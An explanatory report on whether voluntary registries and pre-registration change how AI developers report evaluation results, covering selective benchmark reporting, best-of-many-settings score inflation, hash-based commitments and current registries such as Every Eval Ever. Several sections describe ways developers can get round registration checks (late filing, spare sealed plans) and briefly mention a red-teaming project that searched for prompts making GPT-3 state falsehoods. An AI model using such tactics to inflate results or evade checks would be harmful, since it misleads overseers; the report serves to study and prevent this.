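# Whether voluntary registries of AI evaluations change how developers report results

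## Evaluation registries, pre-registration and gatekeepers explained

An evaluation registry is a public record of tests on AI systems. Whoever runs a test records beforehand what it will measure, files the result afterwards, or does both. Medicine has registries for clinical trials (the best known, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000), and psychologists and economists later built their own. Several research groups now want the same practice in AI.

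A developer, the organisation that builds an AI system, might run thirty benchmarks on a new model and report only twelve on the launch page. The other eighteen might be uninteresting, faulty or embarrassing. Readers cannot tell which, and usually do not know that they were run. Supporters of registries hope to make those eighteen visible, but a developer loses nothing by ignoring a voluntary registry.

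A short search of preprints and the web found no controlled or before-and-after study of whether voluntary registries change how AI developers report results, though one may exist elsewhere. For now, any conclusion has to rest on indirect evidence from fields that have had registries for longer and from what AI developers disclose under other kinds of pressure.

### What the launch page leaves out

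An evaluation is any test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. It might be a set of exam questions, a team of experts trying to provoke bad behaviour, or a trial in which people attempt a task with and without the system's help. A benchmark is a type of evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so anyone can compare systems on it. Burnell (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describes how testers usually give a system many instances of a task, such as images to classify, score each answer 1 or 0, and average the scores into a headline figure. That average can hide large differences in performance. In Burnell's example, a system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but got darker-skinned women wrong 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time.

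Developers usually publish their scores in a model report, which is released with the model and is also called a model card or system card. It is a first-party report, meaning that the developer tests its own product and writes up the results. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for registering AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues examined recent system cards from some of the largest developers. They found very little about why the developers had chosen those benchmarks or whether they had run others and left them out. The usual justification for a benchmark was that it was popular.

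Outsiders can check whether a developer has reported a result for a given benchmark. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) did this in May 2026 for nineteen benchmarks and four models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1), using the developers' official documents. Such an audit can identify missing results, but it cannot determine whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and left out the result, because the logs are private. Someone else with access to the model and enough money could run the missing benchmark, but that would produce a new score without revealing any the developer had withheld. Results from a second party are also rare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the model-and-benchmark pairs they collected.

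Selective reporting means publishing the favourable tests, settings or outcomes and leaving out the rest. Dropping eighteen benchmarks is a crude example. Carro and colleagues list subtler ones, such as comparing the system with rivals only where the comparison flatters it, or choosing the metric on which it looks best. Some omissions have good reasons, though. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), tells evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test for future use. These are reasons to keep the test questions secret, but much weaker reasons to hide that the test took place.

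### Plans, results and lists of models

Pre-registration means filing a time-stamped plan of a study or evaluation before anyone knows its results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) is a clear example from AI. (P-hacking is trying one analysis after another until something looks significant.) The researchers first ran a pilot on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they filed a plan that fixed the datasets, 11 configurations, the rules for discarding outputs and the thresholds for calling a result hacked. They then waited for new models and tested six, none of which existed when they filed the plan, so nobody could have seen the results beforehand.

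Few evaluators can offer such a guarantee, and developers are the least able to. A developer has its model before anyone else does, so it can run the tests first and file a matching "plan" later. Filing an entry after the work has begun or ended is called late registration, and a time stamp does not expose it when only the developer knows when testing started. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) responds to this objection by proposing that researchers disclose their pilot runs and attest that data collection has not begun. Dishonest researchers can still lie, as the paper concedes, but they would have to make a false statement in writing.

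A registered plan can also be too vague to constrain a study. Economists use the term "pre-analysis plan" only for a detailed statement of the outcomes and statistical tests a study will use. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals and found that pre-registration often came without such a plan, or with too little detail to constrain what researchers did once they had the data. A reader would therefore learn very little from the word "pre-registered" on a model report without opening the registry entry.

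A results registry is a public record of outcomes, filed after the work is done, whether or not a plan was filed beforehand. It is far more useful when there is a plan to compare the results with. *BITSS AM 2026 slides* (2026), a presentation on economics trials, explains that for most published research, outsiders can't see all the questions the researchers set out to answer, so nobody knows what fraction went unreported. Those questions are visible for trials in the American Economic Association's registry, so outsiders can start counting the unreported ones. In the launch-page case, a plan on file would show that the twelve reported benchmarks were part of a planned thirty.

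A registered report is a kind of journal article, not an entry in a registry. Reviewers assess the plan, and the editor provisionally accepts the paper before the results exist, so the researchers know the journal will not reject it for a dull finding. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) left registered reports out of their comparison of psychology papers for similar reasons: peer review changes the study, and provisional acceptance removes a source of bias that ordinary pre-registration does not. Because an evaluation registry cannot offer provisional acceptance, good results from registered reports are weak evidence about how well such a registry would work.

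Model registries list AI systems, whereas evaluation registries list tests. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a database of the most advanced models, with entries on each model's size, training data, computing power and security. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it and revisit the entry twice a year. Like an evaluation registry, the database would include the method and results of any evaluations the developer had conducted, but it would not record what the developer had planned to look for.

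In this field, "register" can also mean a catalogue of evaluation software. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes one, to which contributors add a short file pointing to the code for their test. The catalogue helps people find tests to run, but it doesn't hold plans or results, so a developer could use every test in it without reporting any results.

### Gatekeepers and the scale of compulsion

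A gatekeeper is a body that can refuse something the reporter wants, such as publication, a place in a ranking or access to a market, if the reporter breaks the rules. A voluntary registry has no gatekeeper behind it. More generally, the pressure on reporters can range from none to a legal requirement, and the table lists the steps.

| Step | What happens to a developer that ignores the registry | Who can do it |
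|---|---|---|
| No consequence | Nothing | Nobody |
| Reminder | Someone writes to ask for the missing plan or result | Registry staff, outside researchers |
| Public score | Readers see the gap, or a grade that reflects it | Anyone with access to the public record |
| Refusal | A journal rejects the paper, or a leaderboard leaves the model out | A gatekeeper |
| Legal penalty | A fine, or a ban on selling or using the model | A regulator or court |

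The registry stays voluntary through the first three steps. Reminders and scores can be unpleasant for a developer, but it still gets everything it wanted from the registry. AI has examples of this milder pressure. Reuel and colleagues show readers which details a result lacks and deliberately assign no grades. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, goes slightly further by setting levels of credit that a model report can earn. McKernon and colleagues propose much stronger pressure: fining developers a percentage of annual turnover for failing to register a model, and requiring other businesses to use only registered models. That requirement might well hurt developers more than the fine.

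AI differs most from the sciences that developed pre-registration in how little power gatekeepers have to refuse unregistered work. Vaccaro calls journals and conferences gatekeepers and asks them to encourage or require pre-registration, which makes sense for academics because they need to publish. A company can launch a model on its own website without submitting it to an editor. It may care about a place on a leaderboard or a conference paper some months later, but it needs neither to launch.

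### Four things a registry could change

Put a registry in front of the developer with the thirty benchmarks, and four parts of its reporting could change.

1. Whether it discloses an evaluation at all. At present the eighteen missing benchmarks leave no public trace. An entry for each would give them one, even if the scores stayed private.

2. How exactly it states the plan. "We will test the model's chemistry knowledge" rules out almost nothing. A useful plan names the benchmark, the settings, the number of attempts and the score that would change the developer's mind. The STREAM standard asks for that last item as a minimum: a model report must state what evidence could have significantly altered its conclusion about risk. For full credit it must also state whether the developer had pre-registered that reading of the results, in public or with a credible third party.

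3. Whether it files the result. A developer can register thirty tests in good faith, get a bad score on the twentieth and go quiet.

4. Whether it admits departures from the plan. Plans change for honest reasons, and Carro and colleagues regard a deviation as acceptable if the evaluator explains it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, pre-registered its protocol and sets aside a section for its deviations. Psychologists have often been less forthcoming. In 300 pairs of plans and published papers, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, found departures in every main element of study design they checked, and the papers often failed to report them.

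The number of evaluations a developer discloses and the precision of its plans can change separately. A developer might register all thirty benchmarks it runs with plans so loose that any outcome would fit, or file two precise plans and leave the other twenty-eight tests undisclosed. A rising number of registry entries is therefore evidence only about disclosure.

### Why a difference is not an effect

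If developers who use a registry publish fuller and less flattering results in a few years' time than developers who do not, it would be too quick to infer that the registry caused the difference. Vaccaro makes roughly this inference about psychology, citing smaller effects and more null results in pre-registered studies as early evidence that the reform is working.

Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. Of the pre-registered studies, 55% based their sample size on a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, compared with 23% of the others. Registering may have caused this difference, since many registration forms include instructions to do the calculation. It may also be a selection effect, meaning that careful researchers, who would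 have done the calculation anyway, are more likely to register. Matching studies by topic doesn't remove that effect. Van den Akker and colleagues note that researchers who pre-register may be more junior or more conscientious, which makes causal claims difficult.

*Evaluating the Pedagogical Effectiveness of Study Preregistration* provides some direct evidence of selection. It followed students through their dissertations, and those who pre-registered reported more capability, opportunity and motivation to do so. This evidence is only suggestive because the researchers measured these factors once, at the start, and treated the analysis as exploratory. Correcting for selection also requires knowing the direction of its effect. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, point out that selection could raise published effects if registration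 is most common for well-established experiments in prestigious journals, or lower them if researchers register when they expect a small effect and want to be sure of publication.

Relabelling is a separate problem from selection, which distorts comparisons between developers. A developer that has always written an internal test plan could upload the same document, call it a pre-registration and publish the same twelve scores as before. The number of registrations would rise without any change in reporting, making counts over time misleading.

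Even researchers who know pre-registration well can get it wrong. A 2023 paper by John Protzko and colleagues, who included prominent advocates of pre-registration, reported that 86% of replications succeeded for 16 new findings from four laboratories, and credited practices that included pre-registration. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, in a critique excerpted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), objected that the study was observational and relied on a comparison with older research that had measured replication differently. *Nature Human Behaviour* later retracted the paper. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), a blog post by a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, gives the grounds for the retraction. One was that the team had not pre-registered the analyses behind the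 claim in the paper's title, although the article stated that they had.

Showing that registration changes reporting requires a comparison in which something other than the developer's own inclination, ideally chance, decides who registers. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* uses random assignment at journals. When reviewers ask for new data or analyses, the project randomly assigns authors either to commit to a revision plan in exchange for provisional acceptance or to go through the normal process. By the end of May 2025, the pilot had randomised only 24 manuscripts across seven journals, and five of those had reached a final decision. Journals can also offer provisional acceptance as a reward, which a voluntary registry cannot, so even a clear result would be evidence about a higher step on the scale than voluntary registration.

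An equivalent study for AI would have only a small number of leading developers to work with. Researchers could randomise invitations to register across individual evaluations or model releases. If that weren't possible, they could follow the same developers before and after a registry opened and compare them with developers who could not use it. Either way, they would need a source other than the registry for how many tests each developer had run, including unregistered ones.

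## How a plan registered in advance is meant to limit selective reporting

A developer can run a test in several ways and report only the best result, which raises the published score without improving the model or faking an answer. Registering a plan in advance is meant to prevent this by committing the developer to one way of running the test. How much the plan helps depends on how much this choice alone can raise a score, which simple arithmetic can roughly estimate.

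### The best of ten settings

Suppose a developer tests one model on 500 questions under ten settings, such as ten wordings of the instructions, and the model's true accuracy is 70% under each. The measured scores will still differ by chance. Their standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500, or about 2 percentage points. If the ten errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 73%.

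A developer can fairly choose the best setting, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it. If the developer ran that setting on 500 new questions, it should expect 70% again.

In practice, developers usually test all ten settings on the same 500 questions, which reduces the gain from picking the highest score. If the questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't add to the gain. The expected gain is multiplied by the square root of one minus the correlation between the scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score is near 72%, and with 0.8, closer to 71%.

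The inflation is worse when answers to different questions are correlated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and answers within such a family tend to succeed or fail together. By Kaur's formula, 500 questions in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry only as much information as 263 independent questions. The standard error rises to 2.8 points, and the best score from ten independent settings rises to about 74%. Trying more settings also raises the best score, which should reach 75% with a hundred settings on the original test.

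### Two equal models and twenty benchmarks

Suppose two developers have equally good models and run the same twenty benchmarks. Ignoring ties, each model has an even chance of winning each benchmark, so each should win about ten. If Developer A publishes only its wins, its launch page will show its model ahead of Developer B's on every benchmark listed. Developer B can do the same with the other benchmarks. If each benchmark has 500 questions and both models have a true accuracy of 70%, the average lead on either page will be about 2.3 points. The leads would be smaller if both models answered the same questions, but each developer would still have about ten wins to choose from.

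A developer that also picks its settings after seeing the results can gain an advantage without leaving out any benchmarks. If A runs ten settings on each of twenty benchmarks and reports the best, while B runs only one, and all the runs are equally good, B's run will come top about one time in eleven. A should therefore win about 18 of the twenty benchmarks, and it can publish the full table. This assumes that A's runs resemble one another no more than they resemble B's. If they are more alike, A wins fewer. A rule that developers must report every benchmark would not catch this, so the registered plan also has to name the settings.

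Something similar seems to have happened with Meta's Llama 4 models in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Developers have also tested private versions of their models on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena before choosing which to publish.

It is less clear how common such selection is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on nine benchmarks that leading developers report with their estimated abilities on ten that they don't. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for the benchmarks they report or choose them strategically. This is somewhat reassuring, but nineteen benchmarks may be too few to detect a bias of a point or two. The study also counted a benchmark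 as reported if at least one leading developer had published a score on it, so a developer that hid its own bad score while its rivals published theirs would be hard to spot.

### The choices open to a tester

Vaccaro's paper on pre-registering experiments with AI agents lists about thirty choices that researchers can adjust until they like the result. These experiments treat AI systems like participants in a psychology study, but most of the choices also arise in benchmarks. Testers choose the model and its version, the wording of the prompt, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They also decide how often to retry a failed answer, how software should extract a gradable answer from free text, and whether a refusal counts as wrong or is left out of the average. Twelve wordings, three models and four temperatures alone make 144 combinations.

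The choice of measure can matter even more. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post, gives the example of predicting how often people will re-post a message on social media. A model that predicts only whether a message will get at least ten re-posts can be nearly 100% accurate, because few messages get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation.

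To show the combined effect, Vaccaro ran a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an arbitrary number. The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On its anchoring index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick three models from this range and truthfully report that all three showed human-like anchoring.

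That spread is probably wider than a careful study would face, because each specification used a single estimation question and most researchers would average over all five. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor.

Researchers disagree about whether cheap reruns weaken or strengthen the case for pre-registration. John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that pre-registration works for traditional experiments because they are expensive to run, and that its benefit is hard to see when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the expense limited how many versions researchers tried. Psychologists who must recruit and pay new participants for every attempt won't make 144 attempts, but someone testing a language model can make that many in an afternoon. Cheap reruns do let outsiders repeat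 a published test, but they still can't tell how many other versions the researcher tried.

Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarking less exposed to selective reporting than behavioural experiments, because fixed questions and standard metrics leave fewer choices. That is fair for a multiple-choice exam but less convincing for tests of AI agents, where the tester may also choose the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts.

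Under Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers must record the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the retry limit and how they will treat refusals. They must also report how many prompts they tried in the pilot, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Readers need to know if researchers tried fifteen prompts before registering one, although doing so isn't misconduct. If the design may have to change along the way, researchers register the rule for changing it, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. To show that a finding holds across several models, they list the models in advance and report the results for every one.

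### PREP-Eval, step by step

Vaccaro's template is for academic experiments. PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues, has six phases and covers AI evaluations generally, including those that developers run on their own systems.

1. **Goals and objectives.** The evaluators state why they are testing, what system they are testing and what would count as success. They also list their resources, constraints and risks.
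2. **Evaluation design.** They survey the available tests, choose among them and give reasons, which must go beyond a test's popularity. They also specify the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** They set out the stages and the timetable. At step 3.2 they file the plan, including the goals and the design, in a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** They prepare the test, run a pilot if they need one, and then run the test in full.
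5. **Data analysis.** They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check how robust the results are.
6. **Conclusions and review.** They interpret the results and decide what to do next. At step 6.4 they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

Evaluators run the pilot after registering the plan, and they may adjust the test in response. They may also revise the analysis after a first look at the data. They must document both kinds of change, so how well the plan limits selective reporting depends heavily on how honestly they complete step 6.4. A reader who sees only the plan from step 3.2 cannot tell what the evaluators eventually did.

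The plan can be public or private. Evaluators may share it only with a review board or a secure third party, and may remove sensitive details. This is sensible for, say, a test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons, but it also means that a developer can follow the protocol in full while the public sees neither the plan nor the report. A temporary embargo is a reasonable compromise. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) registered its plan in two parts with the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The first part was filed before the pilot and the second before the researchers saw any of the confirmatory responses. Both stayed hidden until the paper appeared, when readers could compare the plan with the paper.

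Carro and colleagues try the protocol on six cases, five based on existing studies and one hypothetical. In one, they reconstruct the plan for a 2023 project that searched for prompts to make GPT-3, an early language model, produce false statements. Success meant raising the share of false statements from about 30% to above 70%. The example shows that the form can accommodate a real evaluation, but because the project was already finished, it can't show whether filling in the form beforehand would have changed what the team reported.

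### An invented claim, before and after

Suppose a developer wants to announce that its model X beats a rival model Y on a benchmark of 500 chemistry questions. The table shows what the developer might file under PREP-Eval, with a row for earlier runs taken from Vaccaro's template.

| Item | Filed before the test (step 3.2) | Filed afterwards (step 6.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | X and Y, exact versions | No change |
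| Earlier runs | Ten prompts tried on 100 separate practice questions; prompt 4 did best | No change |
| Setting | Prompt 4, temperature 0, one attempt per question | A server fault lost 12 answers; the team reran those 12 once |
| Refusals | Count as wrong | No change |
| Bar | Claim a lead only if X is at least 4 points ahead | X 70.4%, Y 69.8%; no lead claimed |
| Other analyses | None planned | Prompt 7, tried later on X only, scored 73.2%; exploratory |

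Without the entry, the developer could have announced 73.2% for X against 69.8% for Y, and both numbers would have been true. Readers can see from the entry that the developer used prompt 7 only after prompt 4 had failed to produce a lead, and that it never tried a second prompt on Y. No one will stop the developer from printing 73.2% on its launch page, so the entry makes a difference only if somebody looks it up.

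### What a time stamp proves

The comparison in the table is useful only if the developer can't rewrite the left-hand column later. The usual safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the string, and constructing a second file with the same string isn't feasible. An independent service records when it received the hash.

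falsify, an open-source tool, does this for AI evaluations. The tester writes the metric, the threshold, the dataset's hash and a few other details into a small file, and the tool hashes it. In the tool's own example, a model scores 0.934 against a threshold of 0.85 and passes. When someone lowers the threshold to 0.80 after locking the file, the hashes no longer match and the tool flags the file as tampered with.

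A hash can also protect a private plan, since the tester can publish the hash and keep the file. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives its two requirements: the published string must reveal nothing about the contents (hiding), and the person who made it must be unable to claim later that it stands for different contents (binding). A plain hash may not hide a short, predictable plan, because outsiders can hash likely plans until one matches. Adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

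None of this reveals whether a developer had already run the evaluation before registering its plan. A developer could test ten settings on Monday, file a plan naming the best one on Tuesday, then run that setting again on Wednesday and report its score of 73%. The time stamp would be genuine, and the plan would predate the reported run. If the questions are the same and the answers involve little randomness, Wednesday's score will be close to Monday's. Registering late also lets the developer see its score before deciding whether to register at all.

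When falsify verifies a receipt, it prints a warning that the receipt does not show that the run came after the time stamp or that the result is true. On the Manifund funding page *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, the tool's developer says the main remaining technical gap is the lack of a link between the plan and evidence from the run. Even that link would not reveal an AI developer's other runs, because it would cover only the run the AI developer chooses to present.

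Careful researchers can also get the order of plan and results wrong. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) anchored hashes of its plans in the Bitcoin blockchain, where anyone can check the time. For three steps of the study, the time stamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers must rely on the researchers' own logs for the order of events. *LuthorSQL* (2026), which presents a model that writes database queries, kept its plans in a private repository and relied on its own record of the times. For one experiment, it did not save the plan until it saved the results. In another, the plan and the first result were three minutes apart. When a test runs that quickly, the tester's own record is weak evidence of which came first, even if the record is honest.

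### Closing the gap between testing and filing

Carro and colleagues suggest that feedback from reviewers would discourage developers from registering a plan after running the test, because they might have to run it again if reviewers asked for changes. They add that even small compulsory changes from an oversight body could be enough. But nobody can insist on changes in a voluntary registry, so a developer can ignore an inconvenient comment.

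A better safeguard is to have testers register their plan before they can get something essential to the test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes registering a plan for a model that has not yet been released. The researchers took settings that had produced a false finding on one model and checked whether they did so again on the next model released. The false finding disappeared in 17 of 23 cases in one task and 32 of 44 in the other. In the part of the study that the researchers had registered in advance, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

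The 32 of 44, or 73%, is only slightly better than chance. That task asked models which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, for 100 pairs, and counted choosing the second day 53% or more of the time as a false finding. A model guessing at random would stay below that threshold about 69% of the time. Waiting for a new model seems to have removed the advantage of searching for a good setting, as intended, but it couldn't prevent the false findings that such a low threshold would often produce by chance.

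With four companies' models eligible, the median wait would have been only 10.3 days, so outside evaluators could readily use the method. Developers have their own models before anyone else does, so withholding the questions from them would be more practical. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test questions under controlled access, mainly because public benchmarks become less useful over time. If such a body released the questions only after the developer had filed its plan, the developer could not have tried its ten settings on them beforehand.

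### Spare plans and vague plans

Sealed plans allow another form of selective reporting. A developer could file ten of them, each naming a different setting, run all ten settings and open only the plan that names the highest-scoring one. The reported score would again be 73%, but the plan would have a valid time stamp from before any testing. To prevent this, the registry has to show how many plans each developer has filed, including unopened ones.

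*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for checking claims that AI agents have made discoveries. Testers start with a fixed budget for false positives, and each confirmatory audit they begin uses up part of it, even if they never finish. If a developer split a 5% budget evenly over ten audits, each result would have to meet a 0.5% standard. Abandoned audits would then make it harder to claim success on the others. The rule is attractive, but it depends on someone knowing when each audit starts, and a developer working on its own computers can choose not to disclose that.

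Researchers can also voluntarily disclose all their planning documents. *ContextEcho* (2026), which presents a benchmark for long coding sessions, releases all 15 of its planning documents with their hashes. It notes that two were still unsigned drafts and names three analyses that were not separately registered. Readers can discount those parts and trust the rest somewhat more.

A vague plan leaves room for selective reporting even when its time stamp is accurate. This is a particular problem in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour and often adapt as they go. Kaur proposes that, before deciding on a release, developers register the categories of harm, the rate of harm the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the criteria for the release decision.

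The detectable rate matters because a precise plan can still describe a weak test. Suppose a developer registers 520 prompts and says it will treat the model as safe if none produces a harmful answer. By Kaur's calculation, a model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in a thousand would pass 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. Anyone can do this calculation from the plan before the test runs, while it is still possible to ask for a larger test.

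A plan should also specify the unit to be counted, such as prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the figure of four counts prompts. Readers therefore cannot work out how often an individual response was harmful, which is what matters to someone using the model.

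Developers can currently decide which results count as alarming after they see the scores, and they may not want to bind themselves to a decision months ahead. For chemical and biological risks, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) therefore suggests that developers publicly register a set of results that could signal substantially higher risk, while remaining free to revise their interpretation later. This would constrain developers less than a binding decision, but readers could compare any revised interpretation with the original statement.

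### How much of a launch is left

The two common objections to pre-registration are that it takes too much work and that it prevents exploration. Carro and colleagues answer the first by saying that most of the work has to be done anyway, and that doing it early can reveal a flaw, such as too few questions for the intended analysis, before the expensive part begins. They concede that PREP-Eval may still take more resources than other approaches because evaluators have to keep records throughout. Their answer to the second objection is stronger. Evaluators only have to say which analyses they planned and which they added, so the developer in the invented example was still free to try prompt 7.

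They also accept that the protocol could be counterproductive for evaluations on very short timelines, for purely exploratory work, and for routine tests with settled methods, metrics and decision criteria. It applies less directly to uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task.

Together, these exceptions could cover much of a model launch. Timelines are often short. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and Opus 4.8 on 27 May, less than six weeks later. Many of the benchmarks are also familiar. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) drew part of its sample from the benchmark tables in five developers' release reports, keeping only benchmarks that at least two reports cited. Open-ended red-teaming could count as exploratory, and uplift studies are a poor fit. That leaves new or unusual benchmarks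 and planned safety tests that inform a decision. Carro and colleagues say the protocol is most valuable when results must serve as evidence, and those safety tests clearly meet that condition.

Selective reporting works best with standard benchmarks. A developer can run twenty of them, follow the standard method on each, and still choose which ten to report. The exception for routine tests also assumes settled decision criteria, which the results table at a model launch seldom has. A full six-phase plan would be excessive for these tests, but a developer could file a one-page dated list of the benchmarks, the model version and the settings, even in a six-week release cycle.

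## The registries open to AI evaluators and how much they are used

In late 2026, a developer could file such a one-page list on the Open Science Framework or in PRML, a small registry for AI evaluations. Most of the other infrastructure for AI evaluations collects results. In PREP-Eval, Carro and colleagues ask for a time-stamped repository but name no institution to run it.

| Registry | Who runs it | What it holds | If a developer files nothing |
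|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | EvalEval Coalition, a research network | Test results, with settings where known | Other people may add its published scores |
| Evaluation Cards | EvalEval Coalition | Pages built from Every Eval Ever and other databases | Readers see blank fields beside the scores |
| OpenEval | An open-source research project | Individual questions, answers and scores | Other people may add results |
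| PRML | Falsify OÜ, an Estonian start-up | Time-stamped test plans | Nothing |
| Open Science Framework | Center for Open Science, a US non-profit | Plans, data and papers from any field | Nothing |

Anyone can contribute to these registries, and none of them can penalise a developer that stays away.

### Registries of results

Every Eval Ever, a database of AI test results, opened in February 2026. Each record covers one run of a test, including who ran it, on which model, with what settings, and how to read the score (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026, *Every Eval Ever*). Contributors can also attach the model's answer to every question. The main aim is to make results comparable and reusable, not to catch selective reporting. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, rerunning the tests in the database could cost up to $370,000, even without the expensive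 ones that involve AI agents.

Contributors submit records through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and software checks the format. Few fields are required, because a strict standard would exclude many existing results. A developer can therefore file a valid record containing little more than the score on its launch page. Inspect Evals, a catalogue of test code, also accepts tests that don't meet its quality guidelines, though it plans to show users how well each test follows them.

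Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody can delete it or quietly overwrite it. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has two published scores on the benchmark MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, because testers used different software, and the database keeps both. A developer couldn't withdraw an embarrassing score after filing it, but could still choose not to file it.

Question-level records can reveal faults that an average score would not. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, and compared the new scores with the official ones question by question. On one reasoning test, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained empty answers, which had scored zero. The rerun produced real answers and low but non-zero scores.

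OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* presents an archive organised around individual questions. In March 2026 the archive held more than 225,000 questions and 8 million responses from 64 benchmarks. Contributors may leave out their names and affiliations, so readers can't always tell whether a result came from the developer.

Every Eval Ever records when a test was run and when someone created the record, and OpenEval records when each question entered the archive. Neither archive records when the tester chose the settings, so a tester could try ten settings, file only the best, and still fill in every date truthfully.

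### Who supplies the results

By 4 May 2026, Every Eval Ever held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Most of the runs came from sources other than the models' developers. AlphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research preprints, supplied 71% of them, Hugging Face supplied 12%, and leaderboards and independent testing companies supplied most of the rest.

Google DeepMind is listed as the source of 108 runs, ByteDance's Seed team of 261 and Amazon Science of 16, which together make up less than 0.2% of the total. The developers may not have filed even these runs themselves, because the label identifies where a result came from, not who uploaded it. OpenAI is not listed as a source, although its GPT models are the most heavily tested in the database. Five companies built 23 of the 24 most frequently tested AI systems.

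Developers' own scores can still reach the database indirectly, for example when a volunteer copies them from a paper, so the list of sources understates how many first-party results the database contains. The list is better evidence of who files results, and so far people other than the developers have done most of the filing.

### What the Evaluation Cards audit found

Evaluation Cards combines these records with information about benchmarks and models from other databases and presents them as readable pages. The EvalEval Coalition, which has more than 500 members, invites developers to report results and correct mistakes. The Evaluation Cards site keeps blank fields visible because one of its listed principles is "Gaps are data". The site does not grade companies, unlike the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives them public scores.

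In June 2026, researchers from the coalition published an audit in *Evaluation Cards*. It covered about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, then checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to rerun the test. These were the temperature and maximum answer length for ordinary benchmarks, plus a few more for tests of AI agents.

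At least one of these fields was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The audit did not require the random seed or the hardware, so a result that passed could still be hard to reproduce.

Batzner and colleagues found temperature present 23% of the time in the same kind of data, a higher figure than the audit's. They averaged across 31 reporting formats, weighting each equally, so a small, well-documented source counted as much as alphaXiv. The audit's figure is closer to what a reader would find by picking results at random.

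Both the developer and an outside tester published results for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. On average, the outside testers filled in 16.6% of the basic rerun fields and the developers filled in 0.0%. This comparison is more informative than the overall figure because both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks.

The sample is also small and uneven. The 180 pairings make up about 0.4% of the total, and results from the same model report probably share the same omissions. The way the data was collected may also explain some of the gap. Every Eval Ever's software converts the logs of common testing tools, including their settings, whereas a score in a developer's PDF may come without a log. The zero for developers fairly describes what readers could find, but it doesn't show that developers were less willing to share their settings.

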